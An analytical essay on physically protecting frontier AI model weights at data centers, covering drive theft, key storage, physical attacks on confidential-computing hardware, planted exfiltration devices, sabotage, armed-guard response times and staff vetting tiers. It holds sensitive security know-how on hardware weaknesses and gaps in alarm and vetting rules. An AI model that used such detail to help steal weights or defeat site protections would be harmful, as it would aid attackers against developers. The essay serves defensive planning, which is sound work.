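The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a single pocket-sized drive. The machines that run such a model are far harder to steal. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, which VentureBeat describes as a rack-scale system, has 72 GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's calculations) and 36 ordinary processors, and is too large for a person to conceal or carry out.

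An intruder who finds the right drive can take it in seconds, whereas copying two terabytes at two gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes. But a single drive may hold only part of the model's weights.

A thief who has the drive may still be unable to use the weights. If the developer encrypts its storage, the drive holds what looks like two terabytes of random noise, and only someone with the key can decrypt it. A 256-bit key has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, too many to guess. But if the key is stored on the same server as the weights, a thief who takes the server gets both. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips to keep their keys in a dedicated component that the host computer can't read, and to decrypt the weights only inside the chip, which would make a stolen drive useless on its own.

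A stolen encrypted drive is useless without the key, but it might become usable later. The developer can change the keys on its own copies but not on the stolen one, so the old key has to stay secret for as long as the model is worth having. A state could keep the drive for a year while it tries to get the key by hacking or bribery.

Armed intruders can also threaten the people who can unlock the weights. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights, with technical measures such as splitting a secret so that neither person can act alone. This protects well against one dishonest employee, but less well against a raid when both people are in the building. Having the second person in another city would make it more effective against a raid.

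Drives also leave the building, and guards at the data center can do little to protect them once they're outside. Under the SL5 Standard, any transfer too large for an enclave's limited connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, so a courier may sometimes carry the whole model. RAND notes that discarded storage is an easy, low-risk target if nobody has wiped or destroyed it.

### Capturing keys or live memory

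Encrypted weights must be decrypted before a chip can calculate with them. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in use, describes how ordinary commercial systems expose weights even earlier, by sending them unencrypted between the host computer and its GPUs. Someone with physical access could intercept them there.

Capturing a whole model this way is hard. If a two-terabyte model were spread evenly over 72 GPUs, each would hold about 28 gigabytes, or 1.4% of it. A 256-bit encryption key, by contrast, is only 32 bytes. RAND notes that many people think it infeasible to leak all the weights through the faint signals that computers give off, but that an attacker might get a key that way. Someone who already has the encrypted drive needs only the key to recover the model.

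An intruder who unplugs a server and carries it away will usually lose whatever was in its ordinary working memory, which needs power to hold its contents. However, RAND cites attacks that recovered remnants, including encryption keys. The keys that protect data on NVIDIA's GPUs also disappear when the GPU resets, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

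The attacker therefore mostly has to work on running machines inside the building, which takes specialist skills. RAND thinks that probably only large organizations that carry out many physical attacks develop the skills to defeat protected hardware, though capable states can acquire them. Such work takes time, so guards who arrive promptly can interrupt it, and an operator who cuts the power when an alarm sounds may stop it even sooner.

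### What chips can withstand

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data encrypted and isolated, even from the machine's own operator, while a processor works on it. If it could also withstand any physical attack, an intruder would gain little by reaching a running machine. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that it could not be relied on for this, because the threat models of commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. (A threat model sets out which attacks a product is and isn't meant to stop.)

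That finding still mostly holds, but it is a little too broad for NVIDIA. Nertney and Mandakolathur, whose paper Thiergart and colleagues cite, list "basic physical attacks" as in scope, including attaching a device to the connections between components to read the traffic. They list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, along with denial of service, so the hardware does not protect against someone disconnecting the power.

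NVIDIA's protection also depends on the Intel or AMD processor next to the GPU. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device attached to a running server's memory connection exposed data that the processor was supposed to keep secret. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers showed that the attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which is the cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and running approved software. A developer may rely on that proof when deciding whether to send a machine the weights, so an attacker who can fake it might receive them without breaking into the GPU.

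AMD and Intel did not change their positions. AMD has no plans for a fix because its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also left such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025).

Newer hardware closes some gaps. In one multi-GPU mode, NVIDIA's Hopper generation leaves the traffic between GPUs unencrypted. The later Blackwell generation encrypts it, and VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection across the rack. However, encrypting connections does not by itself protect a chip from someone who opens it, and it is unclear whether NVIDIA now covers the more sophisticated attacks. AMD's *Protecting the Public Sector with Confidential Computing* (2026) describes bringing MI400 GPUs into the protected area, but it mainly discusses threats from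 privileged software and administrators rather than physical attacks.

Designs built on these chips have the same gap. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running confidential workloads in data centers, treats the cloud company's software and administrators as untrusted but has to assume that whoever houses the machines won't attack the hardware. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which covers devices outside data centers, also leaves out invasive physical attacks. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), suggests a reason for the gap: chip designers have favored very low overhead, even when that weakens resistance to physical attack. The survey reports that encrypting the link between processor and GPU slows a small model by under 7% and a larger one by close to zero. It concludes that cloud providers must secure the hardware themselves. Customers who buy confidential computing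 because they don't trust their provider's administrators therefore still rely on the provider's locks and guards.

Thiergart and colleagues ask for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data, perhaps including automatic erasure when it detects an attack. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank areas of work. The respondents ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth. Until chips have such features, the building has to provide some of the protection they lack.

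### Planting a device for later

An intruder who can't get the weights in one visit may plant a device or software that captures a key or password later. Planting it takes less time inside than taking a machine apart, and the intruder can leave long before the theft begins.

A planted device still has to send out what it collects. An air gap, the absence of any network connection to the outside, makes this harder but not impossible. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware families over 15 years that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. All 17 had suspected links to states. One of RAND's experts estimated that highly classified networks have about 300 unintended communications a year.

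Limits on outgoing data protect weights much better than keys. At one megabit per second, sending out the weights would take months, while sending a key would take a fraction of a millisecond. If inspectors check the machines weekly and always find a planted device, it lasts three and a half days on average. If each inspection has only a 50% chance of finding it, it lasts ten and a half. Either is long enough to send a key over that connection but far too short to send the weights. The device might also have its own radio, which is one reason for the SL5 Standard's shielding requirements.

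Inspectors need to look inside the equipment as well as around it. Thiergart and colleagues call for X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests on critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward. A guard at the door can't do these tests, and may have no reason to stop an expected worker who is carrying a malicious device. Armed responders don't help in that case either. RAND cites a 2019 news report about Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, in which a mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into either the control systems or an engineer's machine.

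### Wrecking equipment

Encryption does not prevent sabotage. The harm a saboteur could do depends largely on how much the site can lose and keep working. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, a rack of 72 is less than 0.1% of the total, and large training jobs already have to survive hardware failures every day. Losing power or cooling to a whole hall would be much worse, so separating and backing up those systems is a good defense and also helps with accidents.

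A developer can also keep recent checkpoints at a second site. Even if it lost a building, it would then lose computing capacity and time but not the model. But every extra copy is another thing to steal, so a developer worried about both theft and sabotage has to encrypt the backup copies and guard the second site too.

A saboteur might also alter software so that a training run produces a worse model, or one with hidden behavior, while every machine keeps running normally. Guards would probably never know about such changes. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to check a cryptographic signature on all code before running it, which would stop some of these changes.

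Violent sabotage is a better argument for armed guards than theft is, because keeping a decryption key elsewhere doesn't protect equipment from being destroyed. Every minute that guards take away from attackers on the site limits the damage, but this doesn't apply to drones or missiles.

### Overt raids, covert entry and the Chicago robberies

A developer would know about an armed raid at once and could shut machines down, replace keys, search the building and call the government. According to RAND, a raid is also easier to trace than a simpler break-in, because people with the necessary training and resources often have clearer links to whoever sent them. A state would not want them arrested, so the situation could escalate quickly.

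Covert entry avoids most of this. RAND observes that if a location is easy to break into, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to do it, at almost no risk to itself. Ordinary guards and good locks are therefore useful even if the guards couldn't stop an armed assault, because they may force a state to send its own trained people, who are easier to trace back to it.

Armed responders can stop only the intruders a site detects. If it detects 30% of covert entries, even a perfect response force can stop at most 30% of them. Better sensors or two more patrolling guards might then improve security more than heavier weapons would. Threats of retaliation also depend on detection. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by states as the most important area, but such a strategy would do little to deter a state that expects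 its theft to go undiscovered.

RAND's one real example of an armed break-in at a data center is the overt robbery of the hosting company C I Host's Chicago site on October 2, 2007. Data Center Knowledge quotes a letter in which the company told customers that at least two masked intruders had sawed through a reinforced wall, repeatedly used a stun weapon on the night manager and hit the manager with a blunt instrument. ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead* describes the victim as a lone IT worker whom two masked men pistol-whipped and held for two hours.

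RAND calls the victim a guard, but if the press accounts are right, the robbers overpowered someone whose job was to look after computers. In that case, the robbery is weaker evidence about guards than RAND's summary suggests. It is better evidence of what can happen at a site with one person on duty and nobody coming to help. Two hours is enough to copy the two terabytes in the earlier example about seven times.

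The robbers took at least 20 servers belonging to the company and its customers. The servers' value is less certain. Several accounts give $15,000, but Goodin (2007), in *The Register*, attributes that figure to one customer describing his own stolen machines. Miner (2007), in the *Chicago Reader*, put the total at tens of thousands of dollars. The company's lawyer thought the robbers probably knew the building's layout, the company's operations and the technology, according to Miller (2007), in *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion*.

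The thieves seem to have wanted the hardware, but they also took any customer data on the drives, and only encryption could have kept a later buyer from reading it. Fortune (2026) reports that cargo thieves increasingly target AI servers and chips because they are valuable and easy to resell. This complicates the response to a break-in at a frontier developer, because a state could disguise an attack on the weights as an ordinary burglary. The developer would need to inspect the remaining machines as carefully as it listed the stolen ones.

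Thieves can also take hardware without violence. *Two Men Charged in Conspiracy to Steal Computer Equipment From Chicago Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Illinois, describes an indictment accusing a data center engineer of conspiring to steal servers and hard drives from his employer between 2015 and 2018. If the charges are true, the scheme ran for years at sites in two states without an intruder for an armed response force to confront.

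### When armed guards are worth having

Armed guards are most justified against violent sabotage and against raiders who could force staff to unlock the weights or hold the building long enough to work on running machines. These attackers all need time inside and are likely to set off an alarm. Guards are poorly suited to stopping a planted device, which calls for inspection, or a stolen drive, which calls for encryption with the key kept elsewhere.

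A developer should therefore usually fix its key storage before it pays for a protective force. If the weights and their key are in the same room, guards have to stop every attempt, because a single quick theft gives the thief usable weights. Storing the key elsewhere and using machines that erase themselves when tampered with would leave the thief with an unreadable drive, even if the guards never noticed the intrusion. These measures can't protect the power supply or the night staff, so a site that is critical to its owner or government may need armed guards even if its weights are very hard to steal.

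## Armed response around the clock

At sites that need armed guards, the guards have to reach intruders before the intruders finish, and then stop them. The guards have to be able to do this at any hour of any day, so most of the cost is staffing.

### The time left after an alarm

Suppose intruders need 5 minutes to get through a data center's barriers and another 4 minutes at the machines. If a sensor at the fence detects them as they start, guards have 9 minutes to stop them. Guards who arrive 5 minutes after the alarm have 4 minutes to spare, while guards who take 15 minutes arrive 6 minutes too late.

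Suppose nothing detects the intruders until they reach the last barrier, which takes them 1 minute. Only 5 minutes remain, so guards with a 5-minute response arrive just as the intruders finish. If anyone spends even a few seconds checking the alarm, the guards arrive late. The table also includes a case where the only sensors are inside the room with the machines.

| Where the first alarm sounds | Time left | 5-minute response | 15-minute response |
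|---|---|---|---|
| At the fence | 9 minutes | 4 minutes to spare | 6 minutes late |
| At the last barrier | 5 minutes | No margin | 10 minutes late |
| Inside the room | 4 minutes | 1 minute late | 11 minutes late |

Guards can also lose time by sending a patrol to confirm the threat before the main force leaves. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* warns that this makes the overall response much longer than checking by camera or sending everyone at once. If the patrol takes 3 minutes and the main force then takes 5, even an alarm at the fence leaves only 1 minute to spare.

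How long guards have to stop intruders depends on what the intruders are trying to do. A thief carrying a drive still has to get out of the building, which gives the guards a little longer, but someone who can transmit a stolen key by radio doesn't need to leave.

### Stopping the intruders

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, each US plant must be able at all times to detect and assess an attack, interdict the attackers (get in their way) and neutralize them (stop them).

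Detection, timely arrival and winning the fight must all succeed in the same attack, so their probabilities multiply. If a site detects 90% of attacks, its guards arrive in time for 80% of those, and they win 70% of the resulting fights, it stops about half of all attacks (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). Better weapons would improve only the guards' chance of winning the fight.

Response time should measure how long it takes for enough guards to arrive. If two guards reach the door in 4 minutes and eight more arrive after 12 minutes, a site facing six armed intruders probably has a 12-minute response time.

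The guards also need to know whether they are supposed to enter the building. If they only surround it, they can stop a thief from leaving with a drive, but the people inside can keep wrecking machines or working on a running server.

### The 5- and 15-minute limits

Thiergart and colleagues apply ICD 705's 5-minute response limit to open storage, where sensitive material is accessible outside containers. The 15-minute limit is for closed storage, where staff lock the material in government-approved containers before leaving it unattended.

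The SL5 Standard leaves out an exception in the government's rules. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) allows a 15-minute response for open storage also if the site has "security in depth," meaning outer layers that raise the chance of detecting an intruder before entry. The Code of Federal Regulations has the same exception for Top Secret material.

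One layer is enough if the site's accrediting official accepts it. A fenced compound with a controlled gate or a contractor's compound with its own response force can qualify. Most large data centers could probably qualify.

A company that builds the fence Thiergart and colleagues suggest could use the government's exception to lengthen its response time from 5 minutes to 15. In the example above, guards who would have arrived 4 minutes early could then arrive 6 minutes late. The government's list doesn't require the fence to have sensors, although the accreditation checklist includes a question about them.

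Security in depth also allows weaker walls. An open storage room that has it needs only three layers of wallboard on studs, while the specifications suggest steel mesh or plywood reinforcement for a room without it. Their rules for overseas sites refer to these reinforced designs for five minutes of protection against forced entry.

The stricter option pairs a wall that takes five minutes to cut through with an armed response within five minutes. Those times match only if the alarm sounds when the cutting starts. The sensors have to be inside the room unless the accrediting official approves others, and they are mainly motion detectors and door switches, so someone cutting through a wall might not set off an alarm until they were already inside.

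These times appear to still be in force. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a major update to ICD 705 that focuses on radio shielding and other emissions, and mentions no change to the times for intruder alarms. After a government memo of May 4, 2026, the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield reported that version 1.5.1 of the specifications remains the baseline. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2021) issued that version with a memo describing changes to a chapter other than the one with the alarm times.

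### Who has to respond, and whether they need weapons

The ICD 705 rules on alarm response don't require responders to be armed. The accreditation checklist includes a question about whether the guard force is armed, but "no" is an acceptable answer. The rules also set no minimum number of responders.

They also don't clearly require the first people who arrive to go inside. The response force has to take "appropriate steps" to protect the facility, within the limits of a written agreement. Then someone with access to the material has to arrive, inspect the inside and reset the alarm. That person may have up to 60 minutes, unless the accrediting official sets another time. A site could therefore meet a 5-minute limit even if nobody looked inside for an hour.

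Contractors that hold classified material fall under a separate rule, *Safeguarding classified information* in the Code of Federal Regulations. It allows the contractor's own guards, guards from an alarm company, a subcontracted guard service or the local police to respond to alarms. If none of these is available, the overseeing agency may approve ordinary employees with clearances as the only responders. The alarm rules contain no provision on weapons.

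Responders under this rule must find out whether someone broke in and, if possible, help catch the intruder. If the alarm resets and they see no damage, they don't need to enter. If there is damage, an uncleared team must wait outside for a cleared one.

The time limits also allow some leeway. The agency can allow up to 30 minutes for Top Secret material if traffic or distance makes the normal limit impractical, and contractors must meet the limit only 80% of the time. This leeway may be reasonable when a faulty sensor or a door left open sets off an alarm, but an attacker who has watched the site can choose the hour when guards are slowest to respond.

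The UK Department for Work and Pensions' *Security Standard Physical and Electronic Security Part 1* defines response as action that prevents an attack from achieving its goal. An AI data center needs this kind of response, but the US alarm rules require something closer to an investigation.

The US approach probably makes more sense for secret documents than for model weights. A spy often wants to read documents without anyone knowing, so discovering the break-in is useful even if it is too late to stop it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Open storage areas* requires construction that leaves visible evidence of a break-in. A developer would also want to know that someone had stolen its weights, but by then the thief could be running them.

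### Applying a rule for rooms to a campus

A running cluster is most like open storage, because staff can't lock thousands of servers in safes at the end of the day. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Physical and Technical Security Standards for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) defines open storage as storing and processing material without approved containers.

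The 5-minute limit seems the better fit, although a company might argue that encryption makes its drives equivalent to closed storage. The definition of closed storage refers to a physical container, and chips need decrypted weights to run the model. Under the SL5 Standard, however, the company's own security officer approves the site, and a 15-minute limit would be cheaper.

A cluster with staff on site at all hours also resembles a third category, continuous operation. The specifications require a 5-minute response for such facilities overseas but don't list a response time for those in the US. A data center that runs around the clock with almost nobody inside wouldn't fit this category.

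Under the specifications, staff arm the alarm system when the last person leaves, which may never happen in a hall where technicians work all night. Emergency exits stay alarmed, but motion detectors are of little use where authorized people are moving around, so the site depends on someone noticing a stranger and being able to call for help. The government requires a duress alarm for continuous operations at the riskiest overseas locations, and a data center would benefit from one too.

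The rule for Top Secret open storage requires responders to "arrive" within the time limit. The meaning of "arrive" is fairly clear for a single room but less clear for a campus. On a campus 1 kilometer long, guards could reach the gate in 2 minutes and still be far from the intruders. Someone running in heavy equipment at 3 meters per second needs more than 5 minutes to cross the campus. A vehicle averaging 30 kilometers per hour takes 2 minutes, but the guards still have to get through the building's doors.

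The SL5 Standard's interlocking doors and escort rule could slow the guards further. However, the government's specifications require an emergency plan that covers letting emergency personnel into a SCIF. A company that adopted this requirement could decide in advance how armed guards would get in.

The specifications allow one false alarm per 30 days for each separately controlled section of the alarm system, so a campus with 40 sections could have 40 false alarms a month and still comply. Guards who respond to false alarms every day will probably start to respond more slowly.

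The specifications allow for a SCIF that fills an entire building, so they are of some use at this scale. A company could also reduce the area that needs a fast response by keeping the weights in one building and posting its responders beside it. Offices and cooling equipment elsewhere on the campus could then have a slower response, unless sabotage of the cooling was also a major concern.

### How many people it takes

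Keeping one guard on post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week. That requires 4.2 full-time people working 40 hours each, not counting leave and training. Keeping ten guards on duty at all times therefore requires at least 42 people.

Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about 5.1 people. This assumes that each guard works 40-hour weeks and spends five weeks a year on leave or sick and four in training, which leaves 43 working weeks, or 1,720 hours, to cover the 8,760 hours in a year. Ten posts would need about 51 people. Longer shifts do not change these totals. If RAND's "multiple armed guards" means two on duty at all times, a facility would need about ten people.

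A site also needs people to support the responders. US nuclear plants must have two alarm stations with at least one operator in each, someone on site with authority to direct the security force, and someone in a bullet-resistant structure who controls the final entry point. If a data center copied these posts and added two people to search vehicles around the clock, it would have 16 posts in total and need about 82 people to staff them.

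If each person cost $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), the force would cost about $12 million a year, or about 0.1% of the construction cost of a $10 billion site. Cost is probably not the main obstacle for a site that large, but it might be for a company with a dozen smaller sites. A campus too large for one group to cover in time could need a second group of ten, which would require about 51 more people.

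Setting up the force quickly may be harder. The Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) gives one indication of how long this can take. The US nuclear regulator issued new orders on threats and guard training in April 2003 and finished approving the plants' revised security plans in October 2004. The process took 18 months even though the sites were already under security rules. Some of that time went to the regulator's review, which a company acting alone could skip, but the SL5 Task Force's six-month target still looks optimistic for a site that starts without a force.

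### What carries over from nuclear plants

US nuclear plants must have at least ten armed responders available inside the protected area at all times. These responders can't have other duties that might interfere with responding. Each plant has to work out whether its own defense requires more than ten. It may also add armed security officers, who must be on site too.

| Question | ICD 705 alarm rules | Nuclear plant rule |
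|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of responders | None | Ten |
| Do they have to be armed? | No | Yes |
| Where do they wait? | Not specified | Inside the protected area |
| How fast must they be? | 5 or 15 minutes | As fast as the plant's defense plan requires |
| What must they achieve? | Protect the facility until someone can inspect it | Interdict and neutralize the attackers |

The nuclear rule sets no general limit on response time, which is a strength. A 5-minute response is too slow if the intruders need only 4 minutes, and unnecessarily fast if they need an hour. Each plant has to set its own times to fit its barriers and the equipment it must protect.

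Much of the plant's security system would suit a data center. Sensors at the plant's perimeter must detect an attempt to get through the barrier before it succeeds, and guards need video from before and after the alarm. The plant must ensure that no single act within the threat it has to plan for can disable both alarm stations. An operator in one station can't unlock a protected door unless the operator in the other agrees, so an attacker would have to deceive or corrupt two people.

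Plants must also identify their most important groups of equipment, taking cyberattacks into account. A data center could do the same for its key storage, power and cooling. Plants must be able to show the regulator that their guards can do their jobs, and must design their entry systems to let people in quickly during an emergency.

The number ten is less applicable to model weights. It comes from a rule meant to prevent severe damage to a reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, either of which could endanger people far from the site. A successful raid on weights needn't be a disaster, because a developer can encrypt them and keep a backup copy elsewhere, which is impossible with a reactor core.

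Theft may be harder to stop than sabotage in one way. A reactor's defenders still succeed if attackers reach some equipment without causing serious damage, but a developer may lose everything it was trying to protect if they steal a single key. A data center with poor key storage could therefore need a faster response than a nuclear plant.

The nuclear rule also depends on a "design basis threat", the attack that the regulator tells plants to prepare for. The guards don't have to be able to defeat a stronger one. RAND's OC4 and OC5 describe attackers' budgets, time and expertise, but don't specify the number of armed attackers or their weapons. Until someone defines both for AI data centers, there is no good way to tell whether ten guards are too many or too few.

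### Making the intruders' task longer

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that former government officials, lawyers and people in the industry suggest bringing security at some data centers closer to that of nuclear plants. Salute, which provides services to data center operators, told the outlet that inquiries about security had recently jumped.

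For now, data center owners mostly decide how much physical protection they want, and the companies involved protect data largely with methods like encryption. As of April, the Trump administration had not indicated that it wanted new security requirements specific to data centers.

There is a good argument for spending on delay and encryption first. A stronger door that adds 7 minutes of delay after the alarm has the same effect on timing as guards who arrive 7 minutes sooner. In the first example, a 15-minute response would then arrive with 1 minute to spare. The door also doesn't require the 5.1 people needed to staff one guard post all year.

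Encryption can delay a thief much longer. Suppose intruders who could have taken a usable copy in 4 minutes must instead spend an hour attacking protected chips. Even if the first alarm sounds at the last barrier, 61 minutes remain. The police might then respond in time, and the developer could arrange their response in advance, much as nuclear plants seek agreements with police that include estimated response times.

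A developer could also have the machines erase their keys when an alarm sounds. This takes seconds, less time than any guard needs to respond. But if every false alarm stops a training run, staff will be tempted to turn the feature off. Erasure would probably work best if it required two separate signals, such as a breached wall and movement inside.

Guards are still necessary, because delaying an intruder only helps if someone is coming to stop them. Encryption doesn't slow down a saboteur, who may still need only 4 minutes. If a site's owner can't accept those 4 minutes of damage, the site needs stronger barriers with sensors in front of them, armed responders very close by, or possibly both.

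Guards can't do much about attacks like the March 2026 drone strikes on Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East, which caused temporary outages. Brian Levine, a former Justice Department prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves against a bomb from an F-16.

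## Clearances and vetting for guards and site staff

The 82-person force in the nuclear-style example would also give foreign intelligence services 82 more people they could recruit. Guards know patrol times and camera locations, which are useful to a thief even if the guards never use a computer. RAND describes a 2017 case in which a London Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB device in the street. It held confidential details of the airport's patrols and cameras.

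RAND's lists add an insider threat program at SL3 and occasional tests of employees' integrity at SL4. The SL5 Standard has a more detailed system for deciding whom to trust.

### Five tiers of staff

Under the SL5 Standard, a company assigns every position to a tier from SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to the most protected models and to security-critical infrastructure. SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers custodians of the weights.

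Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86". On the real SF-86, applicants for US national security jobs list their past homes and employers, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. At the top two tiers, it also interviews the applicant and the applicant's references.

| Tier | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations | Rescreening |
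|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Private SF-86 | Periodic criminal checks, account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, consent to monitoring | Every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | Same | Same | Same | In between |
| SenL-3 | Same | More | Adds reporting of foreign contacts, limits on outside work | In between |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews | More | Adds notice of travel, acceptance of two-person approval | In between |
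| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Adds custodian rules, limits on later employment | Every 13 months |

The company also rescreens people who move to a higher tier or whose monitoring raises concerns, and it can suspend their access. New staff can start work before their vetting is finished if other controls compensate.

The standard doesn't place guards in a tier and leaves detailed definitions to a separate SenL Framework. Someone who controls the alarms and door locks presumably belongs near the top.

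### Who may enter a Red Zone

Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders, must be continuously accompanied by a SenL-5 holder, and the site must log everything the escorted person does. Governments have similar rules. For example, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires a suitable clearance and a briefing for unescorted access to Top Secret areas.

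The rule that two authorized people must always be present is ambiguous. Thiergart and colleagues call it "two-person integrity", which normally means that nobody is ever in the room alone. Read literally, though, the rule would keep two people in the room even when there was no work to do, which would take about ten staff. It is also unclear whether a visitor counts as one of the two. If visitors don't count, two SenL-5 holders would have to be present whenever a plumber visits.

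The escort rule also applies in remote offices, so a researcher in San Francisco needs SenL-5 or an escort to work on the protected network. Either a company gives many of its researchers the strictest vetting, or very few people use the network.

### An alarm at night

If a motion sensor goes off in an empty Red Zone, four armed guards could reach the door within 5 minutes, but the escort rule would require them to wait if none of them held SenL-5.

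The company could keep two escorts on site at all hours, but this would take about ten more SenL-5 staff and could send people whose job is to look after weights into a gunfight. Keeping escorts on call at home would be cheaper, but if they live 20 minutes away, the intruders in the earlier example, who needed 9 minutes from the fence, would finish long before an escort arrived to open the door.

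Alternatively, the company could vet the guards to SenL-5. Keeping ten responders on duty takes about 51 people, so the company would have to rescreen about 47 guards a year, which seems manageable. The Task Force designed SenL-5 for people who handle weights, though, and guards have no reason to handle them. The company could give guards physical access but no computer accounts. It would also have to keep guards from serving as the SenL-5 custodian who must help approve operations on weights.

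The standard doesn't resolve this, and in the June update the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* leaves the escort rule unchanged.

The rule comes from NIST's catalog, which would allow an exception for alarms because organizations can define their own authorization for unescorted entry. The Task Force chose only the SenL-5 clearance. The catalog's *PE-2 Physical Access Authorizations* describes access by role, with duty officers, regular maintenance staff and emergency medical staff as examples.

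An attacker who had bribed a guard could exploit an exception by tripping an alarm to get that guard inside. Guards who enter under an exception should therefore go in together, and SenL-5 staff should search them and inspect the machines afterward. It is probably best for the company to vet its own responders to SenL-5 and keep a narrow exception for police, firefighters and paramedics, whom it can't vet.

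### Technicians, cleaners and vendors

Night alarms should be rare, but technicians go in every day to replace failed hardware. If ten technicians without SenL-5 are at work around the clock and one escort can watch two of them, the site needs five escorts on duty at all times, which requires a staff of about 26 who do little else. Vetting the regular technicians to SenL-5 and escorting only visiting specialists would probably be cheaper.

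The escort also has to understand the work. A guard can see that a visiting engineer has wandered off, but may not notice the engineer installing a part that doesn't belong. One of the site's own technicians would be a better escort for that kind of visit.

Fake janitors at a London bank showed that cleaners need watching as much as engineers do. At a small site, SenL-5 staff could do the cleaning themselves.

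Some vendors can pose a security risk without sending anyone to the site. RAND describes how attackers broke into the retailer Target by compromising its heating and cooling contractor and using the contractor's access to Target's network. An air gap can stop this kind of attack as long as nobody plugs in the contractor's laptop, but an escort can't.

A company could easily have more than 100 SenL-5 holders, counting guards, technicians and researchers. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. The SL5 Standard puts people who are allowed into the room in the same tier as people who are allowed to use the weights, which makes it harder to keep the second group small.

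### What a government clearance adds

Thiergart and colleagues describe SenL as the strongest approximation of a clearance program that the private sector can manage. The largest gap is in records, because government investigators can search intelligence files that companies can't see. Those files might show, for example, that an applicant's business partner works for a foreign spy agency. A company has to rely on sources such as court records, credit reports, references and the applicant's own answers.

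The government also has more power over applicants than private employers do. Lying on the SF-86, the federal questionnaire for security clearances, is a crime that carries up to five years in prison, while someone who lies on a company's version of the form mostly risks losing the job. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors, with an exception for some guard companies screening applicants.

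Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that California, where most frontier developers are headquartered, regulates background reports that employers buy from outside investigators. The employer must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a candidate its counterintelligence assessment.

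A developer can't get around these limits by buying clearances for its guards, because a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor each applicant. The applicant's job must also require access to classified information. A private company's weights aren't normally classified, so guarding them doesn't meet that requirement. Hiring guards who already have clearances helps only partly, since a clearance becomes inactive when no sponsor needs it.

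Private vetting is more frequent than government vetting, at least on paper. DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026), from the US defense agency that vets contractors' staff, ends periodic reinvestigations for cleared contractors and requires an updated questionnaire every five years. Over ten years, a SenL-5 guard would go through about nine rescreenings, while a cleared contractor would submit two updated forms. But the government also runs automated checks between forms, and a single check of intelligence files may reveal more than repeated credit checks.

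Foreign staff are the hardest to vet. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, though a foreigner with rare skills can sometimes get a limited authorization that excludes Top Secret material. The SL5 Standard doesn't bar foreigners from any SenL tier, but the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists how to screen non-US citizens and staff in international offices to an equivalent standard.

The finished standard could be stricter. The Task Force plans to build it on Impact Level 6, the US military's rules for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. According to Second Front, a company that helps software vendors sell to the military, everyone with access to such a system must have an active Secret clearance. The Task Force would have to replace that requirement to keep SenL as a purely private option.

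### How the government could help with vetting

Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting may be inadequate against OC5 attackers, and name three ways the government could become involved: classified contracts, information sharing and new legal authority. A classified contract could give a company grounds to sponsor some of its staff for clearances. Information sharing could be as simple as an agency checking a list of names against its files.

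New laws could give companies access to records they can't get now. Federal law already requires private operators of nuclear plants to send workers' fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal history check. Congress could also exempt a few sensitive AI jobs from state disclosure rules, as Just Security proposes.

The June update gives government a larger role. The SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening* describes two paths, a formal government partnership and SenL, and rates the partnership as stronger. However, the task force's building requirements still replace government clearances with SenL-5, so it is unclear whether a guard with a Top Secret clearance could enter a Red Zone without also holding SenL-5.

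A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with personnel vetting as one option. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. This would ease the conflict with California's rules, but the employer and a rejected employee might never learn the government's reasons.

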